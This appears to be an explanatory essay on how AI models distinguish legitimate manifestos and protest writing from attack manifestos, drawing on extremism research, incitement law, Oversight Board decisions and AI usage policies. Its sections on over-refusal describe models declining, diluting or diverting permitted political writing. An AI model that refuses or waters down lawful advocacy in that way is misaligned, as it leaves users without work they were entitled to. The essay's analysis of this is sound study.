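# How AI models tell legitimate advocacy writing from radicalizing manifestos

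## What users ask for and why the decision is hard

A manifesto is a public declaration of political aims, grievances and demands. Parties, strike committees, art movements and student groups write them. People now ask AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude for help with manifestos, as well as petitions, open letters and protest speeches. All of these are advocacy writing, which is any writing intended to win support for a cause, however angry or one-sided.

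A few requests come from people who are preparing violence or who want propaganda that might move others to it. These requests can look very much like legitimate ones, and the model often has only a paragraph of instructions to tell them apart. Obvious clues such as anger, urgency and hostility to an opponent are poor ones, because they are also normal in legitimate advocacy.

### The manifesto as a form

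Unlike protest texts, early manifestos came from sovereigns, armies and churches, which issued them to tell subjects what those in power intended. Erkel (2025), in *The Intertextual Aesthetics of Contemporary Art Manifestos*, takes this history from the literary scholar Martin Puchner, who credits the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848 with turning scattered texts into a distinct genre. The form also descends from petitions, collective pledges and declarations of principle, according to Bag (2008) in *Words that Shook the World*. A petitioner asks an authority for redress, whereas a manifesto writer, on Bag's account, writes in defiance, wants to direct the near future, and fails if readers are persuaded but not stirred.

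To stir readers, the author needs a wrong, a "we" who suffer it, an opponent who is responsible, and a demand. The literary scholar Janet Lyon says a manifesto usually contains a selective, impassioned history of oppression leading up to the present and a forceful list of grievances. Because that history is selective, a model that insists on adding the other side's case has written something other than a manifesto. Lyon argues in *Manifester og offentligheder* that writers on many sides have used the same structures and phrases in many political eras.

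Erkel lists commands, repetition, exaggeration and a "we" set against a "they" among the features of the style. The "we" turns scattered readers into a group that could act together, and the "they" identifies who has to change. Urgency is meant to move readers who already agree but would rather wait.

The US Declaration of Independence, as transcribed by the National Archives, has all of this. The "we" is the people of thirteen colonies and the opponent is the British king. Most of the text describes the wrong, in eighteen charges against him, one of which has nine parts. The signers call revolt a "duty" as well as a right, plead "necessity", and claim for the new states "full Power to levy War". They write of the British as "brethren" who have ignored the ties of blood. They also accuse the King of stirring up "merciless Indian Savages", a phrase that degrades whole peoples. Someone searching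 only for grievance, necessity, kinship and contempt for outsiders would find all four in the founding document of a democracy.

Marx and Engels go further in *The Communist Manifesto*. They write that communists can reach their ends only by "forcible overthrow" of existing conditions, invite the ruling classes to "tremble", and close by calling on the workers of all countries to unite. Universities assign the text every year, but revolutionaries have also acted on it, which shows that the same words can affect readers very differently.

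Violent metaphor also makes the decision hard. A critic in Bookforum observes that manifesto writers like to use violent images and dare the reader not to take them literally, and cites a 1992 lesbian manifesto whose writers declared themselves the apocalypse. That declaration is harmless, but the same critic also quotes the *SCUM Manifesto*, a 1967 feminist text with a line about striking in the dark with a knife, and its author later shot the artist Andy Warhol. It is hard to see how the wording alone would have distinguished her line from the harmless ones.

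### Attack manifestos

An attack manifesto is a text that someone writes to explain or publicise violence they then commit or attempt. The forensic linguist Julia Kupper and the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy call it a "targeted violence manifesto". Their paper *TRAP-18 Indicators Validated Through the Forensic Linguistic Analysis of Targeted Violence Manifestos* defines it as a text meant to justify violence against a specific target, which the author, usually working alone, finishes before the attack. Kupper and Meloy collected thirty manifestos from attacks and one foiled plot between 1974 and 2021. Twenty-four were written and six spoken, and the longest ran to over 17,000 words.

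The shortest, at 26 words, shows how loose the category is. It was a social media post that one attacker put up just before he opened fire. A year later, *The Contagion and Copycat Effect in Transnational Far-right Terrorism* (Kupper, Christensen and colleagues, 2022) listed the same man as having left only an announcement, not a manifesto. A more serious difficulty is that the definition depends on the attack, which is a fact outside the text. Until the attack happens, anyone judging the text has only the words and whatever else they know about the author.

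The plainest reason to write a manifesto before committing a murder is to justify it. Kupper and Meloy cite another from earlier research on lone attackers, which is that without a stated motive the public may take the act for the work of a madman, leaving the attack "message-less". Kupper and colleagues add that the author wants to control how others tell the story afterwards, which is why some attackers send the text straight to news organizations. A 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, did this just before stabbing three girls at his school in 2025, according to Baumgartner (2025), in *AI at the Centre*. The text also marks its author as a member of an online movement, even when he acts alone. The man behind the 2011 attacks in Norway wrote a 64-page interview with himself, mostly in the first person plural, to seem part of a group when he had none.

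The last purpose is to produce imitators, and there is textual evidence that this happens. Kupper and colleagues compared the writings, posts and videos from ten far-right attacks between 2011 and 2022. Five of the attackers had written interviews with themselves. The man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 asked himself 67 questions. Of these, 49 were identical to questions in the text from the 2019 mosque attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand, and another 17 had only small edits. In places he just swapped in his own target group and country. The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism, separately found that 23% of his text matched the Christchurch text word for word.

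The evidence of copying is weaker in the rest of the chain. Kupper and colleagues conclude that the 2011 Norway attacker's interview was the template for the Christchurch one, and that the three later attackers each drew on an interview written before theirs, but they count many questions as similar even though the wording differs. Some of those are questions that any attacker might expect from a reporter, such as whether he is insane. Part of the overlap could therefore come from attackers anticipating the same questions, except in the Buffalo case, where the copying is beyond reasonable doubt.

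One of the ten, who attacked a mosque near Oslo in 2019, reportedly decided to act only after reading the Christchurch text, eight days before his attack. This is about the most direct link on record between a manifesto and an attack. But all ten attackers came from one ideological current, and the study doesn't count the people who read the same texts and did nothing, presumably the great majority. The study supports the claim that an attack manifesto can help produce another attack, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

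A request to imitate a famous manifesto is ordinary and not suspicious in itself. Erkel shows that manifesto writers have always answered, borrowed from and parodied one another, and describes a web application and a card game that help people assemble new manifestos from the phrases of old ones. Companies also use the form to sell brands. A request to adapt an attacker's text to a new target is suspicious because of which text the user wants to imitate and for what purpose.

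### Extremism and radicalization

Researchers disagree about what "extremist" means, so the word can't settle whether a piece of writing is legitimate advocacy. J. M. Berger, who studies extremist movements, defines extremism as the belief that one's group can succeed or survive only through hostile action against another group. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, defines it as advocating the dominance of one identity-based group over all others, with a dehumanizing view of outsiders that is incompatible with pluralism and universal human rights. *Assessing Violence Risk among Far-Right Extremists* (Ebner, Kavanagh and Whitehouse, 2023) adopts the institute's definition but acknowledges that definitions differ radically between countries, disciplines and institutions. It uses "violent extremism" for extremism combined with a willingness to use violence to advance those beliefs.

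The two historical texts show that the choice of definition matters. The Declaration seems to fall outside Berger's definition, since its signers expect hostility to end with separation and promise to treat the British as friends in peace. The *Communist Manifesto* arguably falls inside it, because Marx and Engels see no way to succeed except by overthrowing another class. Its place under the institute's definition is less clear, because they want to abolish classes rather than put one permanently on top. Yet *Is There a Language of Terrorists?* (Ebner, Kavanagh and Whitehouse, 2022), an earlier study by the same three researchers, used the institute's definition to compare fifteen manifestos. It classed Marx and Engels as ideologically extreme but non-violent and Martin Luther King as moderate, though another team could have sorted them differently.

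Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to accept or support political violence. Researchers disagree about how it happens. The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman divides it into four elements: moral outrage, a particular interpretation of its cause, a match with personal experience, and group dynamics. Others stress a mixture of pressures that push a person out of ordinary life and attractions that pull them into a movement. Ebner and colleagues think that extreme ideas often accompany terrorism but are not necessary for it, and that nobody has firmly established their causal role. They also note that several researchers think counter-extremism work has exaggerated the role of ideology.

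On most of these accounts, a text influences people whose experiences and company have already prepared them for it, so a model cannot judge its effect with any precision from the text alone. The phrase "radicalizing manifesto" implies that the text itself changes its readers, which may sometimes be true.

### The text and the person asking

Most discussions of this subject conflate two questions: how the text would affect its readers if it got out, and what the request reveals about the person making it.

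Suppose a novelist with a publisher asks for the manifesto of her villain, a charismatic man who wants his followers to burn down a ministry. She doesn't want anyone to commit arson, but if the model writes the manifesto well, it may be stirring propaganda that anybody could copy from the book and post under another name. Now suppose a man asks for help with a short, polite letter to his town about how his employer treated him, and mentions that people will read it after Friday, when he will no longer be around to explain. The letter would radicalize nobody, but his request is far more worrying than hers because he may be planning to harm his colleagues or himself.

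A model that examined only the text would refuse the novelist and help the man. If it looked only for signs of danger in the user, it would help the novelist without considering whether the speech needs to persuade people outside the novel. The model therefore has to assess both the text, based on its wording and likely audience, and the user, based on the surrounding conversation.

Violent wording is a weaker sign of a violent author than one might expect. Ebner and colleagues cite the criminologist Ryan Scrivens's study of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, which found that extremists with no record of violence posted more ideological material, and more calls to violent mobilisation, than violent ones did. Only 3% of the attackers in Kupper and Meloy's collection had directly threatened their target. They suggest that an attacker who wants to succeed has little reason to warn the victim. The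 absence of a threat is therefore poor reassurance, although their sample includes only attackers and so cannot show how rare such threats are among people who never attack.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Over-refusal means declining, diluting or diverting a request that the model should have met. It can leave a tenants' group without its leaflet, or a historian without help on a pastiche of a 1930s pamphlet. It probably does the most harm to people who have no speechwriter and are working in a second language. Marginalised groups have long used manifestos, so the harm is also political. Dilution is the easiest form to miss because the user still receives a text, even though it lacks the anger that was the reason for writing a manifesto.

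Wrongful help means meeting a request that the model should have declined. It mainly harms people outside the conversation, above all the people the writer wants to hurt and the readers the text may draw in. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has counted at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 in which generative AI played some part. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026) also reports a test in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism gave terrorism-related prompts to 27 models. A third of them gave answers that the testers judged helpful to terrorist activity. Neither figure is specifically about manifestos. Such plots are few compared with the volume of ordinary political writing, but a single one can kill many people.

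A model that refused to write any manifesto would never help an attacker write one, but it would also fail every trade union and student society that asked. Refusal also prevents less than it seems to, since the Buffalo attacker could copy his text from a document already in circulation. How much a model would help an attacker varies from request to request, and that should factor into the decision.

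### Who decides

The model decides each time whether to write the text, soften it or decline. Many services also run a classifier, a separate program that assigns a text to a category such as "promotes violence", usually with a score. It may check the request before the model answers, or the answer before the user sees it. Human reviewers handle a much smaller number of conversations, those that a classifier flags or someone complains about.

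Classifiers, models and reviewers work from different evidence. A classifier that reads one message at a time can assess the wording but has little information about the author. The model can read the conversation, but it generally cannot verify a user's claim to be a novelist. Reviewers may be able to look at an account's earlier conversations, but they often see the case only after the model has replied.

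## Where law and human rights standards draw the line

Long before AI models existed, courts were separating incitement, meaning speech that urges others to unlawful violence, from fierce but lawful politics. Their tests are worth borrowing, though they differ on how close a speaker must come to causing violence and what he must have intended. They were also designed for judging words that someone has already put before an audience, while a model has to decide whether to draft a requested text before it exists.

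### The American test

The test most protective of speech comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to film a rally where hooded men, some of them armed, burned a cross. In his speech, the leader warned that if the government kept suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 statute against advocating violence as a means of political reform.

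The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the statute punished mere advocacy. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or law-breaking only where the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is also "likely to incite or produce such action". Lawyers usually divide this test into intent, imminence and likelihood. If any of the three is missing, the Constitution protects the speech. It also protects abstract teaching that violence is morally right or even necessary, so an American can print the *Communist Manifesto* or write a new pamphlet calling revolution a duty.

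The bar is so high partly because of how courts used the earlier, looser test. During the First World War, they used that "clear and present danger" standard to convict people who published pamphlets against the draft. Justice Douglas, who agreed with the result in Brandenburg, wrote that the threats in such cases were "often loud but always puny", and that nervous judges had made them look serious.

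The Brandenburg test fits a speaker in front of a crowd better than a document. The Buffalo attacker copied from the Christchurch text three years after it appeared, which is too long a gap to count as imminent. Brandenburg would probably protect the circulation of many attack manifestos, considered purely as speech. The test also covers "lawless action" of any kind, including nonviolent acts. A leaflet calling for an illegal sit-in this afternoon comes closer to its wording than a book praising assassination does, so a model that copied the test could end up treating the leaflet more strictly.

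### The Covenant and the Rabat factors

The main international standard is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. Article 19 protects freedom of expression and sets a three-part test for restricting it. A restriction must be based on a clear law, serve a legitimate aim such as public order or the rights of others, and be necessary and proportionate, meaning it is the least intrusive measure that would work. Article 20 requires states to prohibit "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

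Article 20 is wider than Brandenburg in that it covers discrimination and hostility as well as law-breaking, but narrower in that it deals only with hatred based on nationality, race or religion. A manifesto urging violence against landlords or politicians falls outside it, although a state could restrict that text under Article 19.

Countries have applied article 20 erratically. The UN's human rights office, OHCHR, ran a series of workshops on the problem, and in October 2012 the experts involved met in Rabat, Morocco, and adopted the Rabat Plan of Action. The plan, an appendix to OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), describes how states leave real incitement unpunished while using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. The experts proposed six factors for deciding whether a statement is serious enough to be a crime.

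- Context: the social and political situation at the time, and how far it made violence, hostility or discrimination against the target group likely.
- Speaker: the person's position in society, and especially their standing with the audience they addressed.
- Intent: the speaker must mean to incite. Recklessness and negligence are not enough, and neither is merely passing material on.
- Content and form: how provocative and direct the speech was, its style, and the kind of arguments in it.
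- Extent: how public the speech was, how many people it reached, by what medium and how often, and whether they had the means to act on it.
- Likelihood, including imminence: a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in producing action against the group, by a fairly direct route. Nobody has to have acted on it.

Faith4Rights' one-page summary, *Threshold test* (2022), states that a statement must meet all six criteria before it counts as a crime. The experts also describe a separate category of speech that deserves no legal penalty but still raises concerns about tolerance and civility. Much of the angry advocacy that might make a model hesitate probably falls into this category.

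### Offences that reach further

UK law prohibits much more. Section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* makes it a crime to publish a statement that a reasonable person would be likely to understand as directly or indirectly encouraging terrorism. The maximum sentence is fifteen years. Indirect encouragement includes glorifying terrorist acts in a way that suggests people should emulate them "in existing circumstances". The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Explanation of offence* (2026) gives the example of sharing a picture of the Christchurch attacker online and calling him a "hero".

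The UK offence contradicts the stricter tests on intent and on the likelihood of violence. Recklessness is enough for a conviction, although the Rabat experts ruled it out. Prosecutors also don't have to show that violence was likely or imminent, or that the statement encouraged anyone. But the court must consider the whole statement and the circumstances of its publication, which leaves some room for history and satire.

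The EU's 2017 directive on combating terrorism falls between the UK and US positions. It requires member states to criminalise public messages that advocate terrorist offences, including indirectly through glorification, but only if the author intends to incite such an offence and the message creates a danger that someone will commit one.

Suppose an exile asks a model for a pamphlet honouring the rebels who once took up arms against her country's dictator, and wants readers to learn from their courage. American law protects such a pamphlet, but British law may not, because section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes no exception for violence in a good cause. A model that serves both countries therefore can't rely on a single legal standard.

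The offence also requires publication to members of the public, so section 1 does not cover a draft that stays in a private conversation with a chatbot. A novelist who publishes her villain's speech has a defence against a charge of recklessness if the speech clearly did not express her own views. The Independent Reviewer knows of no reported case in which anyone has relied on this defence.

These rules may change. The British government has asked the reviewer, Jonathan Hall, to examine section 1, and his *Terms of Reference* (2026) include how the offence should operate online. In an earlier report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025), Hall considered seven kinds of terrorist harm that might come from generative AI and concluded that radicalisation by chatbots was the hardest to deal with.

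### Dangerous speech

Susan Benesch, who studies the rhetoric that comes before mass violence, assesses a message by its likely effect on its audience rather than by whether it is a crime. The Dangerous Speech Project, which she founded, sets out her approach in *Dangerous Speech: A Practical Guide*. The guide defines dangerous speech as any form of expression that can make an audience more likely to commit or condone violence against another group.

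*The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech* (Angwin, 2023), an interview with Benesch, presents the framework as five questions: who made or spread the message, who received it, what in the content might convince them, what the social and historical context was, and what medium carried it. The analyst considers how much each answer adds to the danger, then places the message on a spectrum. The guide treats only two elements as essential, inflammatory content and a susceptible audience. An anonymous text can therefore be dangerous even without an influential speaker, which matters for manifestos because their authors are often unknown.

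The guide lists five recurring content themes: dehumanization (describing people as animals, disease or filth), claims that the other group is planning to attack, threats to the purity of one's own group, stories of assaults on its women and girls, and accusations that moderates are traitors. None of these themes makes a message dangerous by itself.

The framework covers more groups than article 20, including occupations such as journalism. But it usually leaves out threats against one individual, and it does not treat the pupils of one school as a group. It would not cover the man with the polite letter about his employer.

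The idea of a susceptible audience is harder to apply online. The Dangerous Speech Project advises analysts to predict how speech will affect the people most likely to commit violence, and it counts a lone attacker as a possible audience. This test works for a radio broadcast in a tense region, but a manifesto on the open internet will almost always reach at least one susceptible person eventually, so the test no longer separates dangerous texts from harmless ones. The analyst then has to judge how inflammatory the text is and how many people seem ready to act on it.

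The project also opposes using the framework for censorship. It prefers to educate audiences and warns that silencing people can make them more likely to turn to violence if they have no peaceful way to express a grievance. A company that turned the five questions into a rule for refusals would be using them for a purpose the project did not intend.

### Two decisions about posts

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews content decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, has used the Rabat factors to decide whether posts should stay up, rather than whether their authors should be imprisoned.

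The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) concerned a Facebook post published in July 2022, days before an official celebration of Iran's compulsory hijab. The post contained the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" and a cartoon of the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, whose beard formed a fist around a chained woman. The slogan literally means "death to Khamenei", but Iranian protesters have long used it to mean "down with Khamenei". Under Meta's internal guidance, moderators had to remove any "death to" statement about a "high-risk person", a category that included heads of state, whatever the context. A moderator removed the post, and Meta barred the user from creating new content for seven days and from posting in groups for thirty. Meta restored the post only after the celebration had passed.

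The Oversight Board found that the post had never broken Meta's rule against threats. The author was not a public figure and did not appear to intend violence, others would have understood the slogan as protest, and violence was unlikely to follow. The Board added that the same two words would be far more dangerous if used about the novelist Salman Rushdie, because of the religious edict against him and the recent attempt on his life.

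In its reply to the Oversight Board, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader*, Meta accepted the guidance on the slogan but said that its "limited ability to know someone's intent" made such cases difficult. The Board could draw on linguists, commissioned research and 162 public comments, whereas a model has to decide within seconds, usually from the conversation alone.

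The outcome was the opposite in the Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025). In July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, England, and false rumours that he was a Muslim asylum seeker helped set off a week of riots. One Facebook post urged people to smash mosques and burn buildings where migrants lived. Another gave the time and place of a gathering, with a picture, probably AI-generated, of a giant man in a British flag T-shirt chasing Muslim men. The third was a similar picture of four Muslim men, one with a knife, chasing a crying toddler outside Parliament. Meta left all three up, and after the Board took the case, it reversed its decision only on the first.

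The Oversight Board decided that all three posts should come down. None had a large recorded audience. Two had passed 1,000 views and the third had not. The Board reasoned that during riots, even an obscure person's post could spread and do great harm.

The speakers in both cases seem to have been fairly obscure, so the outcomes differed mainly because of context and the likelihood of violence. Judging by wording alone would have given the wrong results, since the Iranian post contained a literal call for death and the picture of the giant man came with no violent words.

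The riots decision is less convincing on intent and on the third post, the toddler picture. The Board covered speaker, intent and extent in one short passage and seems to have inferred intent from the content. It also said that "each post directly calls for or encourages violence", which doesn't fit the picture well. The picture broke a different rule, against depicting a religious group as criminals. A court applying all six factors strictly might not have convicted its author, though a looser reading is easier to defend when the penalty is removing the post.

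### The factors applied to a request

Suppose a user in a fishing town asks a model to polish this invented flyer:

> For ten years the foreign trawlers have emptied our bay, and our government has waved them in. We wrote letters and nobody answered. On Saturday at six we go down to the harbour, and no trawler sails. Let them be the frightened ones this time.

The model can judge content and form better than the other factors. Most of the flyer is ordinary advocacy writing: it describes a wrong, speaks as a "we", names an opponent and makes a demand. The last sentence is ambiguous, because "them" could mean the owners, the officials or the crews. If it means the crews, the flyer threatens people it identifies by nationality, so it falls within the subject of article 20. The model can notice the ambiguity and ask who is meant.

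The user's intent is partly visible. The flyer announces a blockade, which may well be illegal but isn't violent. Other messages might change that assessment, for example if the user had also asked where the crews sleep. He could still be lying about his aims, and the model cannot check.

The model also has some information about context, such as the history of fishing disputes, and it may find recent news with a search tool. But it could easily miss that somebody set fire to a crew hostel on Tuesday. UNHCR's *Hate speech severity assessment*, which the UN refugee agency adapted from the Rabat test, stresses that assessors need a deep understanding of the local language, culture and politics.

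The model mostly can't assess the remaining factors. The user may say that he is secretary of the fishermen's cooperative, but the model can't check this or tell whether the town would follow him or laugh at him. The extent is also unknown, perhaps even to the user, who might print forty copies or post a video that a million people watch. The flyer gives a day and an hour, so the gathering is clearly imminent, but the likelihood of violence depends on the crowd, the police and the local history.

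On this information, the flyer is not incitement under the Rabat test. But a model that applied the test mechanically would almost never find incitement, because a statement must meet all six factors, at least three of which the model cannot establish. That would be a poor reason to help with every request. It seems better for the model to consider how much the missing facts could change the answer. If the user were a popular leader in a town where people had already attacked crews, the flyer's last sentence would be dangerous, but the rest would still be a call to a blockade. A flyer telling readers to burn the hostel on Saturday with the crews inside would be unacceptable under any plausible facts about the speaker or the audience.

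### Whether a company should refuse lawful speech

Much of the writing that a model might treat as borderline is lawful, at least in the United States. The tests above limit what governments may punish, but they don't determine whether a private company should let its model write such texts.

One argument for letting companies decide is based on their own freedom of speech. The American free-speech organisation FIRE argues in *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* that AI models' output is protected expression, and that the engineers and users who produce it practise a craft much as writers and journalists do. In its view, officials who press a developer to change its model's answers are therefore censoring speech. FIRE's example is a Missouri attorney general who threatened to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism.

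FIRE is defending companies against governments, but its reasoning seems to cover a model's refusals too. A newspaper may turn down a column, and the columnist can take it elsewhere. Refusing to draft a text is also milder than removing a post, since the user keeps whatever he has written and can still publish it. And while a court can hear evidence about the speaker and the audience, a model that lacks this evidence might reasonably be more cautious.

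The argument against such refusals is that companies have their own responsibilities. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) bases this argument on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework under which companies should respect human rights even where governments make conflicting demands. Article 19 gives political criticism especially strong protection. Many businesses build products on the same few models, so one model's refusals can spread to every product built on it without users knowing why. The Board found in its own tests that models were less willing to criticise repressive governments, and it warns of "censorship-by-proxy".

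These positions conflict less than they appear to. FIRE is mainly concerned with who may force a company to change its model's output, and the Board with how a company should use its freedom to decide that output. One can accept both and conclude that a company may decline to produce lawful writing but owes its users a good reason.

The three-part test from article 19 is a sensible check on that reason, even though it doesn't bind companies. Users should be able to read the rule, its aim should be to prevent harm rather than avoid controversy, and the response should be the narrowest one that works. Refusing the whole harbour flyer would fail the last condition, because only one sentence is in doubt. Refusing to write a polished essay on why readers should one day kill their Muslim neighbours would pass, although Brandenburg might well protect whoever published it.

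## What AI companies and platforms allow

Users can check two kinds of document to find out whether a model will write their manifesto. Every large developer publishes a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with the product, and customers who break it can lose their accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long documents on how the model itself should behave, which shape what it writes.

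The usage policies' dates span almost two years. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* dates from 12 November, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, previously called xAI, dates from 14 August and covers the company's model, Grok. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has not changed since 17 December 2024.

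Meta's policies are harder to classify. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* has no date and covers an older model that anyone can download. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has nearly the same rules on violence. A separate policy covers models that Meta offers through its own API, and the August 2026 terms recorded by ConductAtlas refer to that policy. The table covers only the Llama policies.

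| Company and date | Violence | Hatred | Politics | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Bans use for terrorism, violence or threats | Bans hate-based violence and harassment | Bans campaigning, lobbying, election interference and demobilization | Case by case, for approved partners |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Bans inciting, facilitating or promoting violence, including against property | Bans promoting hateful behaviour or discrimination | Bans deception, voter intimidation and disruption of civic processes | Disclosed parody, satire and fiction, but only from the impersonation rule |
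| Google, December 2024 | Bans incitement and facilitating violent extremism | Bans hate speech, and also insults | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes | Possible for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or public benefit |
| Meta, Llama only, undated | Bans content intended to incite or promote violence | Bans harassment of groups and some discrimination | No campaigning rule; bans disinformation | None listed |
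| SpaceXSI, August 2026 | Bans promoting critical harm to human life, including pro-terrorist activities | No rule of its own | No campaigning rule; bans fabricated endorsements | None listed for kinds of writing |

### Violence, hatred and lawbreaking

All five companies' policies prohibit terrorism, and asking for a text that urges readers to kill people would break any of them. The policies differ more on lesser violence. Anthropic's covers violence against property and animals as well as people, so asking for a declaration that urges readers to smash a bank's windows would break it even if nobody could get hurt. OpenAI's one-line rule doesn't make clear whether praising violence counts as using the service for violence. The same line appeared in the previous version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025).

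Google's policy on hatred has the broadest wording. Besides hate speech, it bans content that facilitates "the insulting of others", which would exclude most manifestos if read literally, though Google presumably doesn't enforce it that way. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* are more specific about what the model should avoid writing, including calls to attack, injure or kill, and statements that dehumanise people or advocate discrimination because of a legally protected characteristic. A line calling landlords parasites is an insult, but landlords are not a protected group, so the Gemini guidelines give less reason to refuse it.

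SpaceXSI's policy looks the most permissive on hatred, but it bans generating or distributing content that is illegal in the relevant jurisdiction. The exile's pamphlet honouring armed rebels could therefore break Grok's rules in Britain but not in the United States.

Published policies can also differ from the instructions a company gives its own staff. In 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, and Dawn carried the story as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*. The standards prohibited hate speech but, in an exception the Llama policies don't mention, allowed statements demeaning people on the basis of protected characteristics.

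The most awkward gap for protest writers is peaceful lawbreaking. Meta forbids using Llama to "promote" or "encourage" unlawful activity, and SpaceXSI has a similar rule. Google bans content that facilitates violations of law, and OpenAI bans use for "illicit activities". None of them makes an exception for civil disobedience. Anthropic has two further rules that could apply to it. One prohibits facilitating the disruption of transportation systems and other critical infrastructure, and the other prohibits encouraging the disruption of "electoral or civic processes". The second rule's examples are all about voting, but its wording arguably covers a call to occupy a council chamber.

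So the fishermen's blockade flyer might break all five policies even without its ambiguous last sentence. The companies probably didn't intend this and had drug dealing and sabotage in mind. A model that applied the words mechanically would refuse to help with the kind of sit-in that schoolchildren study in history lessons. It is more sensible to read these clauses as concerning serious harm, though a user can't be sure from the text.

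### Fiction, research and news

A novelist who needs a speech for her villain has little written protection. Anthropic makes an exception for fiction in its rule against impersonation and fake personas, but its section on inciting violence has no exceptions. Google's exceptions are wider and apply to its whole policy, but the company says only that it "may" make them, so the novelist isn't entitled to one. OpenAI reserves its exceptions for specific partners it has approved, so they don't help a novelist working on her own.

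The novelist's better argument is that she isn't breaking the rules against inciting or promoting violence, because she is only writing a character who tries to bring violence about. A historian translating an attack manifesto or a reporter summarising one can also argue that they aren't trying to cause violence. Anthropic's revised policy makes this reading easier. An earlier version banned using its products to "depict support" for extremist organizations, which might have covered a novel. The current one bans providing "material support" to them.

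A model may decline such a request even when the user has broken no rule. Anthropic warns that its real-time safeguards may block outputs in such cases. Users used to have little way to find out what had happened. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that, of ten leading developers examined in 2023, only three disclosed how they enforced their policies and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. This has improved somewhat. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* now describes automated and human review, notices to users who break the rules, and appeals for anyone whose account Google restricts. OpenAI offers appeals too, but an account appeal does little for a user whose only problem is a watered-down leaflet.

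### Political persuasion

AI developers have moved towards allowing political writing. Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (July 2024) reported that Gemini was to avoid answering users who asked whom to vote for in the American presidential election. Anthropic once went further and barred customers from using Claude to advocate for a candidate, party, issue or position. "Issue or position" covers practically every manifesto. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (15 August 2025) replaced the company's blanket limits because they had also restricted legitimate political writing.

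Anthropic now objects to deception rather than persuasion. A user may ask Claude for a one-sided declaration against a government, but not for one that fabricates what a minister said, or for fifty letters from invented citizens. Users also may not conceal who sponsors a message meant to influence the public. This rule could cause trouble for a dissident who wants to publish anonymously, because Anthropic's text doesn't distinguish between hiding an author's name from the police and hiding a sponsor from readers.

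Google's rule is also about deception, and neither Meta nor SpaceXSI has a campaigning rule, so OpenAI is the only one of the five that bans honest campaigning. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists no change to that rule.

### What OpenAI's campaigning rule covers

OpenAI's policy mentions "political campaigning" but leaves the definition to a help page. *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines it as generating or distributing scaled campaign messaging that advocates, directly or by implication, for or against a candidate, political party or ballot measure. The messaging can be text, audio or images. The rule applies to everyone, not just official campaigns. OpenAI says the rule is meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI, so the company may well relax it later.

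Under this definition, a request counts as campaigning only if it concerns a candidate, party or ballot measure and the messaging is "scaled". OpenAI gives no number for "scaled", which might mean many versions of a message or one message with many readers. OpenAI's practical advice mostly supports the first meaning, since it tells campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts messaging at scale or automates its distribution.

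OpenAI's examples of permitted use include internal memos, research summaries, slogans for someone to deliver, and help drafting or editing a speech that a person will give. Its examples of prohibited use include campaign emails, text messages and posts, as well as public-facing chatbots and fake voter letters. It prohibits messages tailored to particular individuals or segments of the public even if a human reviews each one first.

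Suppose nurses at a rural hospital want a declaration against its closure. In the first draft, they describe the patients who will have to travel two hours, accuse the health authority of lying, and announce a march. The draft doesn't mention a candidate, party or ballot measure, so the campaigning definition doesn't apply, no matter how angry the draft is or how many people read it.

Now an election approaches, and the nurses add a last line telling readers to vote out the governing party. This meets the first condition. If one of them reads the declaration aloud at the march, it is a speech delivered by a person, which OpenAI expressly allows. If they print it as a leaflet or put it on a website, it is less certain that the policy allows it. The prohibited list includes "posts", but as an example of scaled messaging, and one declaration in one version probably isn't scaled. If they ask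 for twelve versions for different groups, such as pensioners, parents and commuters, they clearly break the rule. So would twelve versions urging people to vote for a ballot measure that funds the hospital.

OpenAI's policy also bans lobbying and "demobilization", but neither the policy nor the help page defines these terms. If the nurses' declaration asks members of parliament to reject the budget, they are lobbying in the everyday sense. This is a guess, but the ban is probably aimed at organised or mass lobbying, since it would be odd to allow a speech against a party and forbid a petition to a legislature. Demobilization normally means discouraging people from voting. Anthropic forbids this only where it involves deception or intimidation, which leaves room for an open call to boycott a rigged election, but OpenAI's ban has no such qualification.

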